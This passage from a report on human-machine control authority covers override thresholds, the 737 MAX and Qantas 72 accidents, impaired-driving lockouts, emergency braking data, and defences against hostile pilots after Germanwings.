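A higher p lowers h/p, so the human should step in sooner. This is because failed attempts also take effort. If half of all attempts succeed, a success takes two attempts on average and costs 2h. A higher p also raises a/(1 − p), because a human who can reliably take control has less need of the machine's agreement. Overriding alone can be the best choice only if the lower threshold does not exceed the upper one, which requires

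p ≥ h/(h + a)

The published rule omits the comparison with h + a, and this matters when p is low. With h = 0.35, a = 0.2 and p = 0.4, it recommends a handover when D is 0.4, although the handover would lose h + a = 0.55 and save only 0.4.

### The 40-step example

Banik and Hovakimyan illustrate the model with a task in which the controller must reduce an error to zero over 40 steps. The human removes 9 per cent of the remaining error at each step and the machine removes 6 per cent, but the human has a higher running cost (1.2 against 1.0 for the same error). The switching cost is 0.35 for the human and 0.2 for the machine. All these costs are multiples of the squared error, so the size of the error does not affect the decision.

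With these costs, p must be at least 0.636 (0.35 / 0.55) before the human should ever override alone. At p = 0.7, D must be between 0.50 and 0.67, and at p = 0.9, between 0.39 and 2. The table shows some values of D for p = 0.9, found by working backwards from the last step with the published formulas.

| Step | D | Best choice if the machine is in control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | The human overrides |
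| 31 | 0.48 | The human overrides |
| 32 | 0.38 | The machine stays in control |
| 36 | −0.03 | The machine stays in control |
| 40 | −0.11 | The machine stays in control |

The human should take over early, because a faster correction then benefits many later steps. Near the end, too few steps remain to justify the effort. Banik and Hovakimyan report that overriding is the best choice in 32 of the 40 steps, but the formulas give 31, so they may have counted the steps slightly differently. They also found that overrides begin only when p reaches about 0.68, because just above 0.636 the range between the thresholds is too narrow to include any value that D takes.

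Hysteresis appears in the last five steps. Machine control would incur a smaller loss than human control, but by no more than about 0.15, while returning control would add a loss of 0.55. A human who already has control should therefore keep it to the end.

### What the models leave out

The model's most important assumption is that the human and the machine minimise the same cost function, so they can disagree about who should steer only if one of them has miscalculated. The machine also cannot take control from a human who does not agree, which excludes systems such as Auto GCAS. Banik and Hovakimyan adapted the model from games between opponents who seize control from each other, but its thresholds do not cover a drunk driver or a hijacker.

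The model also needs a value for p, but it is unclear what to measure. In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, so a better button would raise it. A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), treats p as the human's inclination to override and proposes estimating it from how often the human has overridden. If the estimate is low, the system might alert the human. But a driver may rarely override because the car drives well, and this method could not distinguish that driver from one who was asleep. The formulas fit the first meaning better because they include a penalty to the human for every attempt.

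No people took part in either paper's tests. In the companion paper's simulation, a small drone had to descend to a set altitude. The total cost was 45.6 with the machine always in control, 43.2 with the human always in control and 40.5 with the model's switching rule. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the error exceeded a single threshold, had a total cost of 55.3. The paper attributes this higher cost to unnecessary switches, but the simpler rule switched only 0.92 times on average, against 1.8 for the model's rule. The simulation suggests that switching at the wrong time raises the total cost, but it does not show that chattering caused the simpler rule's higher cost.

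Transferring control can also have little benefit over leaving the human in control. In *Flip-Team*'s simulation of a car keeping to its lane, the model's rule reduced the worst-case cost by about 19 per cent compared with constant automation, but by only about 1 per cent compared with constant human control. The human's override succeeded 60 per cent of the time, below the two-thirds needed to make it worthwhile given the model's costs, so every worthwhile transfer had to be by agreement.

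The thresholds are therefore more useful as a way of reasoning about switching than as settings for a real car or aircraft.

### A checklist for designers

- The operator can reach the override without letting go of the controls and find it without looking.
- It works much as it does on similar machines, and a distinct signal confirms that the machine has let go.
- A fault that makes the override necessary cannot also disable it.
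- The machine warns the operator beforehand if letting go could cause a dangerous jolt.
- The operator gets back working controls, and no other system continues to steer unnoticed.
- A knock or a slumped body does not trigger the override, but a frightened person of ordinary strength can.
- The manufacturer has stated in advance when the machine may ignore the operator.
- Control returns to the machine only when the operator asks for it, or when the benefit clearly exceeds the cost of switching.

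## What wrongful takeovers and lockouts have cost

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both crashed because an automatic system kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*.

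### One faulty sensor

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, so they tend to lift the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and airline crews should rarely have encountered it.

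The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On Lion Air 610 that sensor was a replacement, miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and it read about 21 degrees too high. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that MCAS responded to such a reading by moving the stabiliser nose-down. The pilots could move it back with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but the software treated the release of a switch as a reset. Five seconds later, with the sensor still reading high, it moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

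Each activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Boeing's original design had allowed 0.6 degrees. The stabiliser could move just under 5 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two activations without a correction could use up nearly all of that travel.

MCAS also moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it happened to be. If the pilots undid x degrees after each full activation, then after n activations the stabiliser would be out of position by

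n × (2.5 − x) degrees

If each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the crew reversed only 2, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations, the same error as leaving one activation uncorrected. The pilots' control column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, and the FAA found that after several activations the elevators alone could not hold the nose up.

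The Lion Air captain corrected the stabiliser more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Boeing's pilot manual had not described MCAS. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have given the crew a clue, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display.

Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to such a fault within three seconds. Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, found that this assumption "turned out to be incorrect", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing also had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator. A single activation is fairly mild if a pilot corrects it promptly, and Boeing had classified the hazard accordingly.

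### The cutout switches and the trim wheel

Two cutout switches in the cockpit could stop MCAS by disconnecting the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. A crew had used them the night before the Lion Air crash, while flying the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, from Bali to Jakarta. A third pilot was in the cockpit to help. After MCAS had activated several times, the crew switched off the motor, moved the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

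The Ethiopian crew had more information than either Lion Air crew. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to recognise the fault and to respond with the cutout switches. The Ethiopian pilots used the switches after the second activation. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel beside their seats. The first officer tried and said it was not working.

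The wheel may have been too heavy to turn. It drives a long screw that tilts the stabiliser. To hold the nose up, the pilots had to pull the column back, which raised the elevators, and the force of the air on them loaded the screw and made the wheel harder to turn. The load grows with the square of the airspeed, so it is about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, as at 250. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft exceeded 340 knots. Older Boeing manuals had described a workaround in which pilots relaxed the pull, turned the wheel while the load was lower, and then pulled again. But the nose drops each time the pull is relaxed, and the aircraft was close to the ground.

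About two and a half minutes after the crew used the cutout switches, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so somebody had evidently switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft did not recover.

The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance. The objection is partly fair, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim. Still, the crew had followed the FAA's instruction to stop the motor, which left them with a control they apparently could not move. The override was much more effective early in the failure, before the stabiliser had moved far and the speed had built up.

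### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return to service on 18 November 2020. Its review took more than 60,000 hours of work and led to changes.

| Fault in the original aircraft | Change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors, and a failed one should no longer trigger it |
| MCAS activated again after each correction | It activates once, and again only if the angle of attack has first returned to a low value |
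| Repeated activations could overpower the elevators | It stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the nose |
| The crews could not manage the fault and the warnings it set off | Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots receive more training |
| The sensor-disagreement message did not work on every aircraft | The message is standard |
| A very unlikely computer failure could also drive the stabiliser the wrong way | The flight computers check each other's trim commands and shut down wrong ones |
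| A repair left a sensor miscalibrated | The repair instructions require a final independent check |

The FAA also required Boeing to reroute the stabiliser's wiring. Airlines had to test the sensors and make a check flight before each aircraft carried passengers again, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

The third change matters most for reversibility because a pilot can now overcome a wrong activation by pulling on the column, without first diagnosing it or finding a switch. The FAA also stopped relying on pilots to react quickly, requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how promptly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

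### Qantas flight 72

Comparing sensors does not always stop automation from acting on false data. The Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas flight 72 on 7 October 2008 had three units supplying air and position data, and its computers compared them. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched it down.

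The computers had a filter for such spikes. They compared each angle-of-attack value with the middle value of the three. If a value was too far from the middle one, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's values stayed wrong for a whole second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, however, the computers accepted the next value without the same check. A single spike had passed by then and did no harm, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first got through.

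The spike that got through gave an angle of attack of about 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2. In response, two protective functions, one against stalling and one against the nose rising at high speed, together commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first this had no effect, because Airbus had chosen hard protections for its airliners. The false command ended after about two seconds, and the pilots could then level the aircraft, which had lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it happened again, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet.

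The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, most of them in the first dive. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and the ATSB found that they were injured more often and more severely. The pilots landed at Learmonth, Western Australia, about an hour later.

The pilots could do very little about the cause. False stall and overspeed warnings were sounding, and no message identified the unit that was corrupting the angle of attack data. They had not stopped the first two dives, so they had no reason to rule out a third. Airbus then issued a procedure for switching off a unit that failed in this way, and later corrected the filter. *Qantas Flight 72*, an encyclopaedia article, describes a related incident on another Qantas A330 north-west of Perth that December. That crew used the new procedure and returned to Perth without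 a dive.

### Cars that refuse a driver

A lockout can also happen before a journey begins. Courts in the United States often order drunk drivers to fit an ignition interlock, a breath tester that prevents the engine from starting if it detects too much alcohol. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road safety regulator, says interlocks are proven to prevent drunk driving by people with previous convictions.

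It gives no figure for how often interlocks lock out sober drivers. This can happen when, for example, mouthwash leaves alcohol in the mouth for some minutes. The usual remedy is to wait and blow again, so most false lockouts should be short. Interlocks also require further tests during the journey. If a driver fails one, the horn sounds or the lights flash, but the engine keeps running because cutting it in traffic could cause a crash.

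To cover every driver, Congress directed NHTSA in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (2021) to require that new cars detect impairment and "prevent or limit" driving. A car may detect impairment by monitoring how the person drives, by measuring blood alcohol against the legal limit, or both. Detection must be passive, meaning it cannot require the driver to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

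The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comment in January 2024. In February 2026, it told Congress that no car on sale could passively detect alcohol at the legal limit. One NHTSA assessment had reviewed 331 technologies, according to the agency's previous report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024). NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule as of 24 October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze that is hostile to the law.

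### One trip in a thousand

NHTSA's main worry about systems that stop impaired drivers is accuracy. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, so it says a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors, either stopping sober drivers or failing to stop impaired ones. It knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to that accuracy.

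The regulator's own figures imply more errors than this. One-thousandth of 227 billion trips is 227 million, and nearly all of these errors would be lockouts of sober drivers, because drivers are sober on nearly all trips. NHTSA does not explain the difference. It may assume that most mistakes would happen near the legal limit and would not affect people who had drunk nothing. The carmakers' trade association also gave a conservative figure. In a comment quoted by The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, it warned that one false positive in 10,000 trips could affect thousands of sober drivers a day. With 227 billion trips a year, it would affect about 62,000 a day.

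Drunk driving is far more common than sudden collapse in a pilot, so at the same accuracy a larger share of the detector's interventions would be justified. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If the system were right 99.9 per cent of the time about both drunk and sober drivers, it would stop nearly all of those 127 million trips and 227 million sober ones, so a little over a third of its lockouts would be justified. A sober person who made 1,000 trips a year would be locked out about once a year.

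That may be acceptable. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, and NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a cause in 94 per cent of such crashes, or about 11,700 deaths. If the technology prevented all of them, it would save lives on balance unless more than about one in 19,000 false lockouts led to a death. If it prevented half, the threshold would be about one in 39,000. Most false lockouts would make somebody wait or pay for a taxi.

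But drivers will not judge the system by that sum. Pilots switch off equipment that keeps interrupting them, and drivers who are stranded once a year could demand the right to switch off the system or ask Congress to repeal the law. The House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 to keep the programme's funding, but a bill to repeal the law was awaiting a committee vote.

### People who need to get away

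Opponents of the law often describe emergencies. Keith Self, a Texas congressman quoted in the Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech*, asked people to imagine a woman fleeing an attacker in a car that would not start, or an injured farmer whose truck had wrongly classified him as drunk. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, answered that it affects only people who choose to drive drunk or high. In a fact sheet, MADD (2026) promises everyone else a normal driving experience.

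This would be true of a detector that never made mistakes. MADD has a better case for rejecting the phrase "kill switch" if it means a switch the government could operate, because the law doesn't require one. But a system that wrongly prevents a car from starting strands the driver no matter who designed it.

The examples also point to a weakness in the calculation above, which assumes that false lockouts occur at random across trips. A system that watches a driver's eyes, head and steering might well misjudge injured, terrified or exhausted people more often, and they are the people most likely to need the car urgently. A sensor that measures alcohol should not have this fault. NHTSA considers breath and touch sensors closer to readiness than cameras for detecting alcohol, so the method better suited to emergencies may also be available first.

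Even a correct reading could do harm. A woman who is attacked at home after drinking may be over the limit but still safer driving to the next street than staying. A better sensor would not help her, but the wording of the law might, because it allows a car to "limit" driving instead of preventing it. A rule could let a driver who is over the limit go a short distance at low speed with the hazard lights on, which would be of little use for driving home from a bar. NHTSA has not said whether it is considering such a rule.

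NHTSA thinks that preventing an impaired driver from moving a parked car is probably effective. But it warned in 2024 that if a moving car is stopped in its lane, another vehicle could hit it, or the impaired driver could be stranded somewhere unfamiliar. A false positive would expose a sober driver to the same risks.

### How the errors compare

| Case | How long the error lasted | Could the operator see the cause? | Did control come back whole? |
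|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Most of a 13-minute flight | No | Only between activations |
| Ethiopian 302 | Most of a six-minute flight | Partly, because pilots had been told about the fault | No, stopping MCAS also removed electric trim |
| Qantas 72 | About two seconds for the first false command, though the bad data continued | No | Yes, but the crew could not rule out another dive |
| False reading on an interlock | Usually minutes | Often, because the device shows a failed test | Yes, after a successful test |

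The harm from an error depends more on what the machine was controlling and whether the error stopped by itself than on how long it lasted. A two-second error injured more than a hundred people on the Qantas flight, while a ten-minute lockout in a driveway may only make somebody late. The Qantas pilots got control back because the spike ended. On the MAX, the sensor stayed wrong, so the system took over again five seconds after each correction by the pilots.

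Knowing the cause helps only if the operator can act on it. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches but still could not move the stabiliser. The pilots of the King Air that landed itself in Colorado were much better off, since they knew which system was flying the aircraft and could have cancelled it with one button.

### Needless braking and the crashes it prevents

Accident reports overrepresent failures because nobody opens an inquiry when a flight protection keeps a tired pilot from stalling. The ATSB found that the Qantas flight was the only known case of a protection wrongly pitching the aircraft down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, but it had no matching count of stalls prevented. There is also no public tally of useful MCAS activations to compare with the two crashes.

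Automatic emergency braking offers better evidence, because millions of cars have it and crashes are common enough to count. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the equipment. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often, and cars that warned and then braked did so 50 per cent less often. In 2022 a partnership between carmakers and the US government reported a similar reduction of 49 per cent. The gap between 27 and 50 per cent supports Inagaki and Sheridan's argument that a machine that acts will prevent accidents that a warning does not. However, buyers of cars with automatic braking may have differed from other buyers in ways the study could not fully correct for.

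Cicchino also found that cars that warned and braked were hit from behind 20 per cent more often. Suppose that a group of cars would otherwise have hit the car in front in 100 crashes and been hit from behind in another 100. With automatic braking, those numbers would be 50 and 120, so the total would fall from 200 to 170. That is a 15 per cent reduction, much less than the 50 per cent drop in crashes where they hit the car in front. The extra collisions may not come from false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for a real obstacle can also surprise the driver behind. Cars with an earlier system that braked only at low speed were struck 12 per cent less often, so the increase may not apply to every design.

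Evidence on needless braking is much thinner, and most of it is complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the regulator opened an investigation of certain Freightliner lorries in May 2023, after 18 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the road. Some stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other lorry drivers have told regulators that the shadow of a bridge or a guardrail on a bend set off the brakes. Land Line is the magazine of an association of owner-drivers, which has argued that technology suited to cars may not suit a lorry weighing 80,000 pounds, but the investigation is NHTSA's own. It was still open in November 2026. NHTSA also opened an inquiry in February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking in a fleet of about 416,000 Teslas. Many of those complaints concerned cruise control rather than emergency braking.

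Complaints to regulators do not show how often cars brake when the road is safe. Most drivers will not report needless braking, and some who complain will have missed a real hazard that the car braked for.

NHTSA is still seeking data from the public on false activations of automatic emergency braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The request appears in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026 that also proposes giving large carmakers until September 2031, instead of 2029, to meet a stricter braking standard. The standard would require cars to avoid collisions in tests at increasing speeds, with systems that work at up to 90 mph. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The delay would not remove automatic braking from new cars in the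 United States, almost all of which already have it.

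## What changes when the operator may be hostile

A takeover system's error rates are fairly stable when operators are ill, tired or distracted. An engineer can test a detector on a thousand sleepy drivers and expect similar results from the next thousand. But an operator who wants to defeat the detector can find out what it measures and act accordingly, so the test results become a poor guide to how often it will fail.

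A hostile train driver who knows the alerter's time limit only has to touch a control now and then to avoid setting it off. The alerter will nearly always miss that driver, however well it detects drivers who have collapsed. A prompt to press a button has the same weakness, because a hostile pilot can press the button.

People also defeat tests without meaning any harm. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' report on Germanwings flight 9525, cites figures from an American telephone advice service for pilots. Between 1992 and 1997, 1,200 pilots called it after their doctors had diagnosed depression and advised medication. About 60 per cent said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, and about 15 per cent said they would take it and fly without telling the regulator. Pilots who called for advice may not be typical of all pilots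 with depression.

A pilot who intends to hit the ground must at some point fly towards it, and cannot hide this from a system that monitors the flight path, such as Auto GCAS. To stop a hostile pilot, however, the system would also have to refuse the pilot's override, which Auto GCAS does not do.

### Lockout as an attack

An adversary can also cause the opposite error by making a machine lock out its rightful operator. Suppose an account has a four-digit code and locks after five wrong entries. A thief guessing at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting in before the account locks, but somebody who only wants to keep the owner out can do so every time by entering five wrong codes. Lowering the limit to three cuts the thief's chance to about 1 in 3,300 but makes locking out the owner even easier.

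A hostile operator could also make someone else look unfit. Autoland's false announcement about the King Air's pilots was accidental, but a hostile pilot could deliberately report that a healthy colleague had collapsed, and a system that acted on the report would take control away from the wrong person.

An adversary can choose when an error happens as well as how often. The machine should take over when the probability that the operator is unfit exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the average harm from a needless takeover and M is the harm from a missed one. But somebody who triggers a takeover on purpose will wait until it does the most harm, such as just before landing. If the harm from a needless takeover is then as large as M, the machine should not act unless the operator is more likely than not to be unfit.

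### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit three minutes after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. About half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest available setting. The aircraft descended steadily for just over ten minutes. The co-pilot did not answer controllers' repeated calls on three frequencies or the people knocking on the cockpit door.

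A detector of incapacitation would probably have found nothing wrong. The co-pilot was conscious, and he changed the target speed several times in the first minutes of the descent, so an inactivity timer would have recorded him as active. On the outbound flight that morning, again while alone in the cockpit, he had also selected a target altitude of 100 feet several times, which the BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal. Nobody noticed because the aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions.

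The co-pilot had been treated for depression in 2008 and 2009, and he became ill again in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities, and the pilots who flew with him reported no concerns.

Regulators accept a 1 per cent annual risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. That safeguard is weaker when a pilot is trying to crash the plane, since the other pilot may be outside the cockpit or unable to overcome their colleague. The BEA therefore suggests that the acceptable risk for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times lower, though it concedes that this may be hard to achieve.

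### How the cockpit door worked

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have cockpit doors that could resist bullets and forced entry. The pilots might collapse behind such a door, so there also had to be a way in. On the Germanwings aircraft, the cabin crew had a keypad outside the door, and the pilots had a switch that could unlock the door or keep it locked.

| What the person outside enters | What the pilot inside does | What happens |
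|---|---|---|
| Normal code, which sounds a one-second buzzer | Nothing | The door stays locked |
| Emergency code, which sounds a buzzer for 15 seconds | Nothing | The door unlocks for five seconds |
| Either code | Selects UNLOCK | The door unlocks |
| Either code, or none | Selects LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for five minutes |

The pilot could select LOCK again to restart the five minutes, or cancel it at any time by selecting UNLOCK.

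The emergency code for the cockpit door works like the prompts that test for incapacitation. No response suggests that the pilots have collapsed, so the door opens, while a response shows that somebody inside is awake and wants it closed. This distinguishes an unconscious crew from one keeping out a hijacker, but it cannot show whether the person selecting LOCK is keeping out a hijacker or is a co-pilot keeping out the captain.

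The BEA concluded that the co-pilot kept the door locked, but it could not identify the sound of the switch on the cockpit voice recorder. The recorder captured only one keypad request, about four minutes after the captain left, and it was most probably made with the normal code. There was no 15-second buzzer, which is consistent with the co-pilot having disabled the keypad but does not prove that he did.

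The designers had assumed that any threat would come from outside the cockpit. The BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". It considered a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key that a pilot could take when leaving, and a toilet inside the secure area. The first two would have let the locked-out captain back in. But on a JetBlue flight in 2012, the captain became disturbed, left the cockpit and tried to use his code to return. The first officer, with an off-duty captain's help, kept him out and landed safely. Either device might have let him in.

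Moving the toilet avoids this problem by giving pilots less reason to leave the cockpit, but passengers lose a toilet. Pilots may also still have to go into the cabin, for example to investigate smoke. The BEA recommended no change to the door because it considered attacks from the cabin a greater threat than a pilot's suicide.

### The two-person rule

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines assess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit and keep at least two authorised people there at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually take their place. Airlines in many countries had already done this, and neither EASA nor the FAA knew of any resulting incident. In July 2015 an EASA task force recommended keeping the rule and reviewing its benefits after a year.

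A second EASA bulletin, from 2016, based the rule on each airline's own assessment of safety and security risks (Schmid and Stanton, 2019, *A future airliner's reduced-crew*). Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that it did not make flights safer.

The two-person cockpit rule requires a flight attendant to stay in the cockpit when one pilot leaves, but it does not require the attendant to approve the remaining pilot's actions. The attendant can open the door, and the BEA suggests that another person's presence may also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But an attendant cannot fly the aircraft and may not recognise a dangerous autopilot setting. The rule also gives cockpit access to another person, who could be hostile too.

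A second pilot may not be able to prevent a crash. When a Japan Airlines captain pushed his DC-8's nose down just before landing in 1982, the co-pilot pulled back but could not overcome him, and 24 people died. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir 767 returned to the cockpit and tried to raise the nose, but the relief co-pilot kept commanding it down, and all 217 people on board died. The two-person rule would probably make a deliberate crash harder, but the case for it depends on whether this benefit outweighs the risk of giving more people access to the cockpit. Both risks are hard to measure because such incidents are rare.

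### Who decides which side is hostile

If a second person in the cockpit cannot stop a suicidal pilot, someone on the ground or an onboard computer might be able to. Driscoll examines such systems in *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, a set of slides on research that Honeywell did for NASA. He points out that a system able to overrule a suicidal pilot would also be a new way to attack an aircraft whose pilot poses no threat.

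Driscoll starts from a disagreement in which the pilot and the system each treat the other as the danger. Giving the system authority only when the pilot is hostile would require somebody to decide whether the pilot was hostile, and whoever decided would have the real authority. Driscoll therefore argues that the final authority must be the same in every situation. If the system is to stop suicidal pilots, it must have that authority over all pilots, and he sees no reason to expect it to be more trustworthy than they are. He suggests that a ground operator may be more likely to turn hostile than a pilot, because the operator would not die in the crash and could bring down several aircraft.

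A pilot can endanger an aircraft through many systems besides the steering, so the automation would also have to be able to override nearly all of them. A single fault or intrusion could then affect almost everything on board.

Driscoll reports that in 1999 Britain recorded 18 cases of people impersonating air traffic controllers by radio. Pilots can question or ignore a false instruction, but they could not do so if a ground station controlled the aircraft directly.

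A second ground crew could check the first, but this arrangement cannot both prevent wrongful takeovers and guarantee that help is available. Suppose that each crew has a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile and a one-in-100 chance of being unreachable when needed, and that these chances are independent.

| Rule | Chance that a hostile crew can take over | Chance that nobody can help |
|---|---|---|
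| Either crew can take over alone | 2 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both crews must agree | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 50 |

Driscoll would require two ground crews, using separate radio links, to agree. An airline would then need both to replace one cockpit crew, although it could share them among a few aircraft. He doubts that this would pay.

The one-in-a-trillion figure also depends on the two crews being corrupted independently, and an adversary can undermine that independence. If someone who had corrupted one crew had a one-in-ten chance of corrupting the other, the chance of a hostile takeover would be one in 10 million, or 100,000 times higher. Adding independent components protects well against random faults, but much less well against someone who attacks them together.

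Deliberate crashes are also so rare that an override could do more harm than good even if it seldom went wrong. Including Germanwings, the BEA describes six airliner crashes since 1980 that a pilot caused, or may have caused, deliberately and that killed passengers or colleagues. (It does not list Malaysia Airlines flight 370, whose disappearance in 2014 remains unexplained.) These crashes killed 572 people, or about 16 a year. An override that prevented all of them would save no lives on balance if somebody used it to destroy one airliner carrying 150 people every nine years.

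### A model of a suicidal lone pilot

The problem is more pressing for planned single-pilot airliners, because no colleague would be on board to intervene. Schmid and Stanton modelled such an aircraft with a remote co-pilot on the ground. One monitor would check the pilot's health and another would look for dangerous commands. The remote co-pilot would step in to help if either monitor detected something suspicious. If the monitors indicated that the pilot had lost control, the aircraft would disable the cockpit controls and transfer control to the ground. The remote co-pilot, or an automatic system under the co-pilot's supervision, would then land it.

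Schmid and Stanton tested this concept on paper with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts look for four kinds of unsafe control: a necessary action that nobody takes, a dangerous action, an action at the wrong time, and an action that lasts too long or ends too soon. They then ask which constraints could prevent each one.

Schmid and Stanton's method suggests that the brief selections of 100 feet on the outbound Germanwings flight would have brought in the remote co-pilot. In the model, the pilot then reports that everything is under control, and the remote co-pilot asks nothing further. On the second flight, the aircraft would have locked the pilot out when he selected 100 feet with idle thrust and a high speed. In the model of the Japan Airlines flight, the aircraft locks the captain out when he jumps from his seat, before he can push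 the nose down. Schmid and Stanton conclude that both crashes were preventable in concept.

This is a useful test of whether the design covers known cases, but weak evidence that it would stop the next one. The warning signs were chosen after the crashes, and a pilot who knew the rules could avoid triggering the obvious ones. A commercial pilot who reviewed the model said even a human would find it hard to judge an altitude selection of 100 feet during cruise. In trials of an earlier threat-assessment system, pilots doubted its interpretations. The model also assumes a secure radio link and excludes hacking, so it does not address Driscoll's main objection. Nobody had tested it in a simulator.

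SAFELAND, a European research project, ran simulations in which a ground operator became pilot in command after a lone pilot was incapacitated. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary for the European Union, says participants viewed the procedures favourably and the researchers found no major legal obstacles. It lists health monitoring, automatic landing and backup systems as work still to do. A pilot who resists would be a harder test than the incapacitated pilots in these simulations.

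### What each defence has to trust

Every defence against a hostile operator relies on somebody or something else being trustworthy.

| Defence | What has to be trustworthy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person consent | At least one of the two people | They collude, one coerces the other, or one is absent |
| Authentication | The person who holds the credentials | That person is hostile or acting under threat |
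| Remote third party | The people on the ground and their link to the aircraft | An adversary corrupts or impersonates them |
| Limits on outcomes | The sensors, maps and software | Their data are false, or the harm falls within the limits |
| Delay with appeal | Whoever decides the appeal | The danger arrives first, or a hostile person appeals successfully |

Two-person consent works best for actions that can wait, such as releasing a weapon. An aircraft in trouble may need an immediate response when one pilot is unconscious, so a consent rule for flying needs an exception for incapacity. A hostile pilot could exploit that exception by claiming the other pilot had collapsed.

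Authentication establishes who somebody is but not what they intend, so it would help against people who impersonate controllers but not against an authorized pilot such as the Germanwings co-pilot. It also moves some of the trust to whoever holds the cryptographic keys. Driscoll asks whether an airline could trust a foreign government with its keys, and notes that some countries restrict or ban the import of encryption.

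Limits on outcomes, such as Soft Walls, remove the need to decide who is hostile. But this only partly answers Driscoll, because the machine still overrides the operator at the limit, and an adversary could attack the data it relies on.

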